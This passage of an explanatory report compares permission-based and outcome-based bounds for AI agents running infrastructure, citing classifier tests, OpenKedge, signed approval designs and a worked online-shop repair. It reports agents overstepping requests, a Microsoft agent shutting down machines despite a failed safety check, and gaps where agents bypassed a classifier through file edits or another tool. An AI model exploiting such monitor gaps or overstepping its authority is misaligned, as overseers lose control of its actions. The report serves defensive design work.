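|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real actions in which Claude overstepped | 83% |
| Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | 142 actions beyond an often ambiguous request | 19% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 89% |

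Anthropic strengthened the classifier between March and August, but the March and April tests were only weeks apart, so they differ mainly in the actions tested. Deleting a live database looks dangerous whoever asks for it, but canceling job 4819 instead of job 4812 looks routine, and the classifier can detect the mistake only if it has information about which jobs the user meant. Anthropic hides the agent's reasoning and the results of its commands from the classifier so that neither the agent nor an attacker can manipulate its decisions. This also hides the list of who owns which job.

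Anthropic found a similar weakness in its own March test. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to.

Much of the rest comes from edits to files in the project folder, which auto mode allows without asking the classifier because users can normally review and reverse them. In the April test, those files also recorded which jobs and stored objects existed, and the agent often edited them directly when it couldn't find the usual command. These edits made up 93 of the 253 changes, and 51 of the 93 were unsafe. The shop has the same weakness if its deployment program changes the cluster to match a file that the agent can edit.

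Even among the changes it checked, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. In Anthropic's sample of 10,000 ordinary commands, it wrongly blocked only 0.4%. An operator would therefore get few false alarms on routine work but might get many on loosely worded requests. Most of these false alarms make little work for the operator, because the agent usually finds another way. But after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode hands over to a person, or stops the agent if it is running unattended.

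The April test used one model, simulated tools and one attempt per request, so its percentages may not apply to live work. The test also doesn't show that people would have done better. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three people judged whether a user had authorized each of 106 changes in simulated office tasks. They answered "unsure" in 75 of 318 ratings and reached no clear majority on 28 of the changes. If the request is ambiguous, a reviewer often has to ask the person who made it.

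Auto mode has since become the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. Its own testers quickly stopped noticing danger, so that advice probably works only if the reviews are rare.

Turning each approval into a rule can make approval requests rarer. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that offers several versions of "always allow", such as searching one folder instead of searching everywhere. In recorded runs from the paper's own benchmark, the system let 98.3% of harmless calls through without asking and caught 99.4% of calls that exceeded earlier approvals. In a trial with 16 people, participants granted these limited permissions 3.5 times as often as they granted lasting permission for a whole tool in an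 ordinary system. At the shop, the operator could approve one resize of the checkout and allow similar ones from then on. The operator would be writing the policy gradually, but still under pressure because an agent is waiting.

### Who can write an invariant?

The best evidence on how much work it takes to write invariants comes from computer networks, where engineers have used them for years. Many large companies use Batfish, a tool that predicts where a network will send traffic under a proposed configuration and checks the prediction against rules.

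*Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) reports that Batfish at first required rules written as logical formulas, which was impractical for most network engineers. Plain English was too vague, since "the computers in group A should reach the computers in group B" could mean that all of A must reach all of B, that one computer in A must reach all of B, or several other things. Batfish now offers ready-made questions with blanks to fill in. The shop's operator would have the same trouble with "customers can open the checkout", which doesn't specify how many customers, from where, or how quickly.

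False alarms were another burden. Batfish checks every message a computer could send, including messages with a forged return address. A well-run network drops those, so Batfish would report that the rule "A can reach B" had failed. Enough of these reports can make a real fault easy to miss. Brown and colleagues narrowed the questions, added sensible defaults and showed users more helpful examples, but they don't consider the problem solved. They also argue that nobody can expect engineers to write rules that exclude every uninteresting case.

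The number of invariants depends on what the operator wants from them. Microsoft's Statesman used two invariants to protect ten datacenters from the worst mistakes. A full description of how a system should behave is much longer. *Config2Spec* (Birkner, Drachsler-Cohen and colleagues, 2019) includes an example network with only five routers that needs ten rules, and those cover just two kinds of behavior.

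Birkner and colleagues add that operators often don't know what their networks are supposed to do. Engineers make changes over many years and then leave, and temporary fixes become permanent. One operator told them that a plan to adopt a new monitoring tool had failed because the tool needed a written specification. In *High-Quality Network Specifications via Coverage Analysis and Relational Abstractions*, Xieyang Xu (2024) says complete specifications are hard to write partly because networks change quickly.

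### Inferring the rules from a running system

Config2Spec tries to save operators this work by extracting rules from a network's existing configuration. The operator chooses which failures the rules must survive, such as any two broken links. The software then combines two methods:

1. It picks one combination of failures, calculates where traffic would go, and discards every candidate rule that doesn't hold. This quickly removes most of the false ones.
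2. It gives the remaining candidates to a verifier, which either proves that a rule holds under all the chosen failures or finds a case where it doesn't.

It often finishes within an hour. Networks of more than 150 routers take up to 13.7 hours, depending on how they choose routes.

The extracted rules describe what the network does, which may not be what anyone intended. In the five-router example, router 5 has a filter that blocks traffic to one group of computers, but if either of two particular links fails, the traffic takes another route and gets through. The rules therefore include neither "router 5 can reach this group" nor "router 5 cannot reach this group". An engineer who had meant to block router 5 from the group could notice that the second rule is missing and find the mistake, but software that enforced the rules without a review would miss it.

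At the shop, the same method could detect that the checkout has 12 replicas and that a backup runs every night, but not that the owner wants 25% spare capacity. If someone had switched off the backup job last month, the method would produce no backup rule. Extraction lets operators review some rules instead of writing them, which is easier but still requires someone who knows what the business depends on.

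Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how long operators spend writing and maintaining invariants, or of how that compares with the time they spend on permissions.

### A month at the shop

Without measurements, the best available comparison is an estimate. Suppose the shop's agent handles 90 routine tasks a month, such as resizing services, and 10 novel incidents. The other assumptions are also guesses:

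- The permission policy takes 6 hours to write. Five invariants take 6 hours each, including the software that measures them, and the permissions that stop the agent from bypassing them take another 6. The operator spreads these hours over a year.
- Four changes a month affect the bounds. Each takes 20 minutes to deal with under the permission bound and 30 under the outcome bound. The operator also spends an hour a month testing the invariant checks, including a trial restore of the backup.
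- The permission bound blocks 2 routine tasks and 6 novel repairs. The outcome bound blocks 3 routine tasks, through false alarms, and 2 novel repairs.
- A blocked routine task takes the operator 15 minutes, and a blocked novel repair takes 45.

| Minutes a month | Permission bound | Outcome bound |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 30 | 180 |
| Keeping current | 80 | 180 |
| Blocked routine tasks | 30 | 45 |
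| Blocked novel repairs | 270 | 90 |
| Total | 410 | 495 |

If the shop had only routine tasks, the permission bound would take 140 minutes a month and the outcome bound 405. Each novel incident adds an average of 27 minutes under the permission bound and 9 under the outcome bound, so the two take the same time at about 15 incidents a month. If a blocked repair takes 90 minutes instead of 45, they take the same time at between 7 and 8 incidents, and the outcome bound already takes less time for this shop. The ranking therefore depends on how often the agent meets a new kind of fault and how long a blocked repair takes, both of which an operator could start recording now.

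Approving every change would take operators about as much work as either bound. At five changes per task and a minute per change, an operator would spend 500 minutes a month on 500 requests, and by the end might well be approving them without reading them.

The totals also weight every minute equally. Operators can write invariants when they have time, and most blocked routine tasks can wait until morning. A blocked repair may mean waking someone at night while customers' payments fail, and in this estimate the permission bound blocks three times as many repairs as the outcome bound.

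## Which bounds suit open-ended operations work?

Permission-based and outcome-based bounds stop different kinds of harm, so an operator can't simply choose the one that takes less time to maintain. Engineers who build and secure infrastructure agents disagree about which should come first.

### Start by withholding credentials

An agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, however capable it becomes. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* therefore recommends starting with fixed controls outside the agent that limit its tools, operations and data. A language model can't reliably enforce a limit on itself, even if an operator tells it to. In separate guidance on access permissions, AWS tells customers to assume that an agent can do anything its permissions allow.

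Permission checks can also work from just the caller, the action and the resource, so they still function when an outage has made monitoring unreliable.

The main objection to permission-based bounds is that an agent needs some power to repair anything, and a permission doesn't stop it from using that power at the wrong time. Microsoft describes a case in which its own agent had instructions to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks, but the logging service failed after the third. The agent matched the situation to a past case in which a shutdown had been safe, and went ahead. Withholding permission to shut down machines would have prevented the mistake, but the agent could not then have done its job.

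### Check the state before the command runs

He and Yu argue for OpenKedge on the grounds that permissions can't distinguish a good time to run a command from a bad one. Google Cloud makes a similar point about rolling back a program, which is generally safe but not in every situation. In the Google white paper *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues write that moving traffic away from a group of machines may be low-risk on an ordinary day and high-risk when the region is at its busiest.

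A well-meant repair can also be worse than no repair. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) gives two examples: a restart can corrupt a program's unfinished work, and rolling back a healthy replica can cut capacity just as demand rises. Parisel argues that permissions that look harmless separately can be dangerous together.

Microsoft concluded that no policy can classify actions such as restarts and shutdowns from the command alone. It is building a separate guard that also checks the target and whether the evidence for the action is current.

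State checks cover only the conditions that somebody thought to include, and He and Yu acknowledge that OpenKedge's hand-written rules require human foresight. The checks also need permission bounds to stop the agent from bypassing them.

### No list of invariants is complete

A test of coding agents' file changes suggests how much a list of checks can miss. In *Trust Is Not a Score*, Zabolotnii (2026) had one company's AI model write 124 test cases without seeing the checks that would judge them. The checks let through 35 of the 79 changes the model had labeled as violations. Some of the 35 resulted from flaws in the test or fell outside what the checks were meant to cover. With those excluded, the checks still missed 16 of 62, about a quarter.

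Zabolotnii also tried combining the same checks into a risk score. At its best setting, the score missed exactly the same cases, because combining checks cannot detect something that none of them tests for. These were invented coding cases, so the rate may be quite different for infrastructure.

An incomplete list of invariants can still be useful. A minimum-capacity rule would have stopped the S3 outage even if nobody had predicted the mistyped command. Permission lists are incomplete too, so the operator should also consider how bad the harm would be if a bound missed it. If permissions already rule out destroying data, a gap in the invariants is more likely to leave damage that the operator can repair. This favors using permissions to prevent irreversible harm and outcome checks for most other changes.

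### OpenKedge: permission for one approved change

Clark and Wilson's certified procedures combined the two kinds of bound in 1987, but somebody had to write each procedure in advance. OpenKedge, which He and Yu presented in April 2026, instead creates a narrow permission after the agent has decided what it wants to do:

1. The agent submits an intent, a structured description of the change it wants. It has no credential to make the change itself.
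2. OpenKedge looks up the current state of the system. On AWS, this includes which other resources depend on the target and how much traffic it is handling.
3. Fixed rules approve the intent, reject it or send it to a person. One example rule blocks an agent from changing an item that a person changed within the past hour, if the agent's trust score is below 0.8.
4. For an approved intent, OpenKedge writes a contract that specifies the action, the resource and a time limit.
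5. AWS issues a temporary credential that works only within that contract.
6. A log links the intent, the evidence, the decision and the result.

The agent requests permissions after it has found the fault, so people don't have to predict which ones a repair will need, but they still have to write rules for deciding whether to grant them.

He and Yu tested OpenKedge on two simulated infrastructure cases. In one, an agent tried to shut down a machine it thought was unused, and OpenKedge rejected the request because other programs depended on the machine. In the other, OpenKedge blocked an agent from reducing a cluster's capacity at peak traffic. The cases show that the design can catch these mistakes when its information is correct, but they don't measure how often it would do so in a real company.

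Checking proposals against the rules is unlikely to be too slow. In a separate test with 10,000 simultaneous proposals, each check took 11 milliseconds on average.

### Signed approval and a second look at the state

The system can change after OpenKedge approves an intent. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, therefore add a second check just before the change, along with stricter review for riskier actions. Their June design works like this:

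1. Software turns the agent's proposal into a contract that includes the target, the conditions that must hold and a way to undo the change.
2. It collects evidence, such as performance figures and the incident report, and computes a digital fingerprint of it.
3. It scores the possible consequences and chooses the level of review.
4. If the proposal passes, the software signs a certificate that ties the approval to that contract and that evidence.
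5. A separate program, the broker, checks that the certificate is valid and that nobody has revoked it. It also checks for drift, meaning that the live state has moved too far from the evidence.
6. If everything passes, the broker makes the change with a narrow credential and records the result.

The score in step 3 is a weighted sum of five things: how much of the system the change could affect, how much extra privilege it needs, how sensitive the data are, how hard the change is to undo, and how uncertain the evidence is. Together with the operator's policy, it places each action at one of six levels:

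| Level | Example | What must happen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A diagnostic query | The agent may only read |
| 1 | Restarting a batch of programs | The agent drafts the change and a person submits it |
| 2 | Restarting one program that stores no data | Fixed rules approve it |
| 3 | Scaling or rolling back a release | A panel of automated reviewers also approves it |
| 4 | Changing a firewall or exporting logs | The reviewers and people approve it |
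| 5 | Deleting audit logs | The agent may never do it |

He and Yu ran 500 proposed changes through a prototype five times. Three experts had labeled the correct decision for each change. The prototype chose the experts' level of review 96.8% of the time and cut human approvals by 68.2%, compared with sending every change to a person. Its unsafe admission rate was 0.4%. If that rate held for the roughly 500 changes the shop's agent makes each month, about two unsafe ones would get through.

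The figures come from one workstation, with simulated cloud services and recorded or invented evidence. That is a reasonable first test of the software but weak evidence about live operations.

### Evidence with a veto

Adding up risks can hide a serious one, as the power-grid tests showed for faults. Zabolotnii found the same weakness in decisions about whether to allow an action. One published example of a risk score weights three warning signs at 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, and blocks an action when the total reaches 0.6. A single warning sign can therefore never block an action, however serious the violation. In tests on invented coding cases, this score let through 56 of 63 actions that it should have blocked.

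Zabolotnii proved that when checks give only a yes or no, a score's threshold must be no higher than the smallest weight, 0.25 in the example, to block every violation the checks detect. Any one warning is then enough to block the action, so the score works the same way as a list of vetoes.

Zabolotnii's alternative, the runtime assurance contract, uses vetoes from the start. Even an action that the agent's permissions allow goes ahead only if every mandatory check passes, and an unknown result counts as a failure. Under this rule, Microsoft's agent would have had to stop when the logging service failed, because two of its five checks had no result.

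The contract also ties a person's approval to the exact state and proposal that the person reviewed. Zabolotnii wrote 18 test sequences in which evidence, rules or reviewers changed. The full design handled all 18 correctly, while a version that kept old approvals after the changes handled 13. In a later test on 72 simulated attempts to merge code, the contract made every decision correctly, but so did an ordinary program with the same information. The benefit seems to come from checking current evidence rather than from this design, and none of the tests involved infrastructure.

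He and Yu's consequence score is also a weighted sum, so a small but permanent deletion could get a low score. Their design partly guards against this by letting the operator set a minimum level of review for each type of action.

### A combined design in use

Google runs a system that combines permissions, state checks and human approval. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe AI Operator, an agent that investigates alerts and chooses repairs. It has no standing access to live systems and must send each repair through a separate program called Actus.

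Actus first does a dry run, which predicts the effect of a change without making it. It also checks that the repair relates to an open incident and doesn't conflict with any other action. If the risk looks too high for the agent to act alone, Actus sends the request to an engineer. After a repair, Actus checks whether it worked. Engineers also have a "Red Button" that pauses every agent action in progress and blocks new ones.

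Google's AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents. It repairs minor ones by itself but needs approval for critical operations. This is good evidence that a large company can run this kind of design, but the white paper doesn't report how many harmful repairs the checks stopped or missed.

### Four kinds of work

The right balance between the bounds depends on what the agent is doing:

| Kind of work | Main bound | What should support it |
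|---|---|---|
| Reading and diagnosis | Permission | Limits on how much load a query can create |
| Routine reversible changes | Outcome | A short list of allowed commands |
| Novel repairs | Outcome | Bans on irreversible actions, and a person for cases the rules don't cover |
| Deletion and changes to access rights | Permission | Human approval, and a delay before deletion takes effect |

**Reading and diagnosis.** The main danger is a leak of private data, which the shop's invariants would miss. Permissions are also fairly easy to write here, since most investigations use the same logs and performance figures. *AOI* (2026), a design for operations agents, separates read-only diagnosis from repair partly for this reason. A diagnostic query can still slow a busy database, so the operator should limit how long such queries may run.

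For routine reversible changes, the operator knows the commands in advance, but how much change is safe often depends on the load. An outcome check can adjust to the load. Where the safe amount never changes, as with restarting a program that stores no data, a permission is enough and takes less work to maintain than an outcome check.

Someone must also decide which changes count as reversible. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) separates changes with a well-tested rollback from those with lasting side effects, such as restructuring a database. In *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026), an engineer, not the agent, records which changes are reversible. The operator needs to review these records. Papapanagiotou and colleagues point out that a rollback becomes riskier when dozens of other changes have gone out since the earlier release, because it may also remove security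 fixes included in those changes.

**Novel repairs.** The operator can't list the commands for a fault that nobody has seen, but can still describe how a working online shop behaves. Software can then test a proposed repair against that description before it reaches customers. GuardedAct, the system in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026), first runs the repair in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the live system. It predicts how far any damage might spread, and blocks the repair unless its confidence that the repair can be rolled back is high enough.

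Relying mainly on outcome bounds here goes further than the cloud companies currently do for important systems. Google leaves novel situations to people, and Microsoft currently requires a person to approve every change. Their caution is sensible while nobody has measured how well the checks work on real incidents. An operator can start by requiring approval for every novel repair, then drop that requirement for types of repair on which the checks have given correct results many times.

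**Deletion and changes to access rights.** A mistaken deletion may be permanent, and an agent that can change access rights can remove its own bounds. The agent should therefore not be allowed to do either by default. AWS expects some limits to remain permanent even for agents with a good record, because the consequences of a mistake would be unacceptable. A delay such as Railway's 48 hours can make some deletions reversible, so the operator can restrict those less.

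### A repair nobody planned for

Suppose 3% of the shop's checkout requests time out at the busiest hour, but this time the latest release is not the cause. The agent investigates with a read-only credential and finds a damaged index in the order database. The database uses this index to find one customer's orders without searching all of them. Nobody has written a procedure for this repair.

The agent proposes to build a new index while the shop keeps taking orders. Building the index changes no orders, and the software can remove it afterwards, so the operator's rules allow the proposal to go on to testing.

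The software restores last night's backup to a separate machine and tests the repair there. The repair works, but it takes 12 minutes and uses 40 gigabytes of disk space. The live database has only 30 gigabytes free. A full disk would stop the database and break the rule that the primary must be running, so the software rejects the proposal and sends the agent the reason.

The agent then asks to delete the damaged index to make room, a request that the people who wrote the bounds did not foresee. Deleting an index loses no orders, and all the shop's invariants would probably still hold, but the agent's permissions forbid deleting anything. The operator on call, rather than the agent or the checking software, should decide whether to make an exception. The software sends the operator the request with the size of the index, the result of the trial and a list of the programs known to use the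 index.

The operator could approve the deletion for that index alone, but in this case prefers to add 50 gigabytes to the disks of the primary and both copies. This costs a little more but leaves the old index in place until the new one works.

The agent submits its first proposal again. The software takes fresh readings, finds 80 gigabytes free and confirms that both copies are running. It then issues a credential that lets the agent build one index on the orders table during the next 30 minutes. After the build, the software monitors the checkout for 15 minutes. It keeps the index if the time-outs have stopped. If the checkout is worse, it removes the index, using a permission that the agent does not have.

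Afterwards the operator adds an invariant for free disk space and has to decide whether the agent may delete damaged indexes without approval in future. One successful repair is little evidence for a general rule, so it would be reasonable to keep requiring approval.

If the operator had not answered, the deletion would have remained forbidden. Under Zabolotnii's contract, silence also never counts as approval, and the action waits or stops when a reviewer misses the deadline. The software should contact a second person, because the checkout is still failing.

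### If the model of the system is wrong

The trial used last night's data on a machine with no customers. On the live database, the build might take much longer and slow the checkout further. The software can limit this damage by monitoring the checkout's error rate during the build and canceling the build if the rate rises.

Hidden dependencies are more dangerous. Suppose an accountant's monthly report uses the old index but runs from a laptop that is missing from the shop's list of programs. OpenKedge would have the same gap if its map of dependencies were incomplete. The certificate in He and Yu's later design would not help either, because a valid signature shows where evidence came from, not whether it is true.

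The permission bound gives some protection against such mistakes. The agent can't delete the old index by itself, so a gap in the list doesn't immediately break a report. The operator might know about the laptop, although a person can miss a dependency too.

### If an attacker controls the checker

A combined design gives great power to the software that checks and carries out changes. As He and Yu concede about their own design, an attacker who compromises one of its trusted parts, such as the signing keys or the broker, defeats all of its protections.

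The shop can reduce the damage by limiting the checker as well. One program should approve changes and another should make them, each with its own credential. Neither credential should permit deleting orders, disks or backups, or changing access rights. An attacker who took over both programs could still stop the checkout but could not use those credentials to erase the orders. A backup with another provider would protect against an attacker who found a stronger credential.

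The checks also have to cover every route to the live system. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026), a follow-up to their June design, states that the protection works only if the systems that accept changes refuse everyone except the broker. It is easy to miss a route. Microsoft recently found that its agent could carry out a blocked action through another tool that its checks did not cover.

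### If the checks delay an urgent repair

In a typical case, He and Yu's automated reviewers took 185 milliseconds. At 24 failures a second, about four requests would fail in that time. At the same rate, 17,280 requests would fail during the 12-minute trial, and another 14,400 would fail during a ten-minute wait for the operator.

The operator can save time by matching the test to the risk. The software can cancel an index build at any point, so it could skip the trial, estimate the space needed from the size of the old index, and stop the build if the disk starts to fill. A change to how the database stores orders should get the full trial even during an outage.

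The checker may also fail during the outage. If it refuses everything when it can't get current readings, the agent can't repair the fault that cut off the readings. People therefore need a separate means of access. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* allows emergency access, with its use logged. He and Yu recommend keeping emergency operations inside the system where possible, granting narrow permissions that expire quickly, and reviewing the operations afterwards. They still list emergency access as a serious risk, because people under pressure may abuse it or come to rely on it.

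The shop's emergency credential should belong to a person, and the agent should not be able to access it. The operator should also practice using it, including with the checker switched off, to find problems such as an expired credential before an outage.
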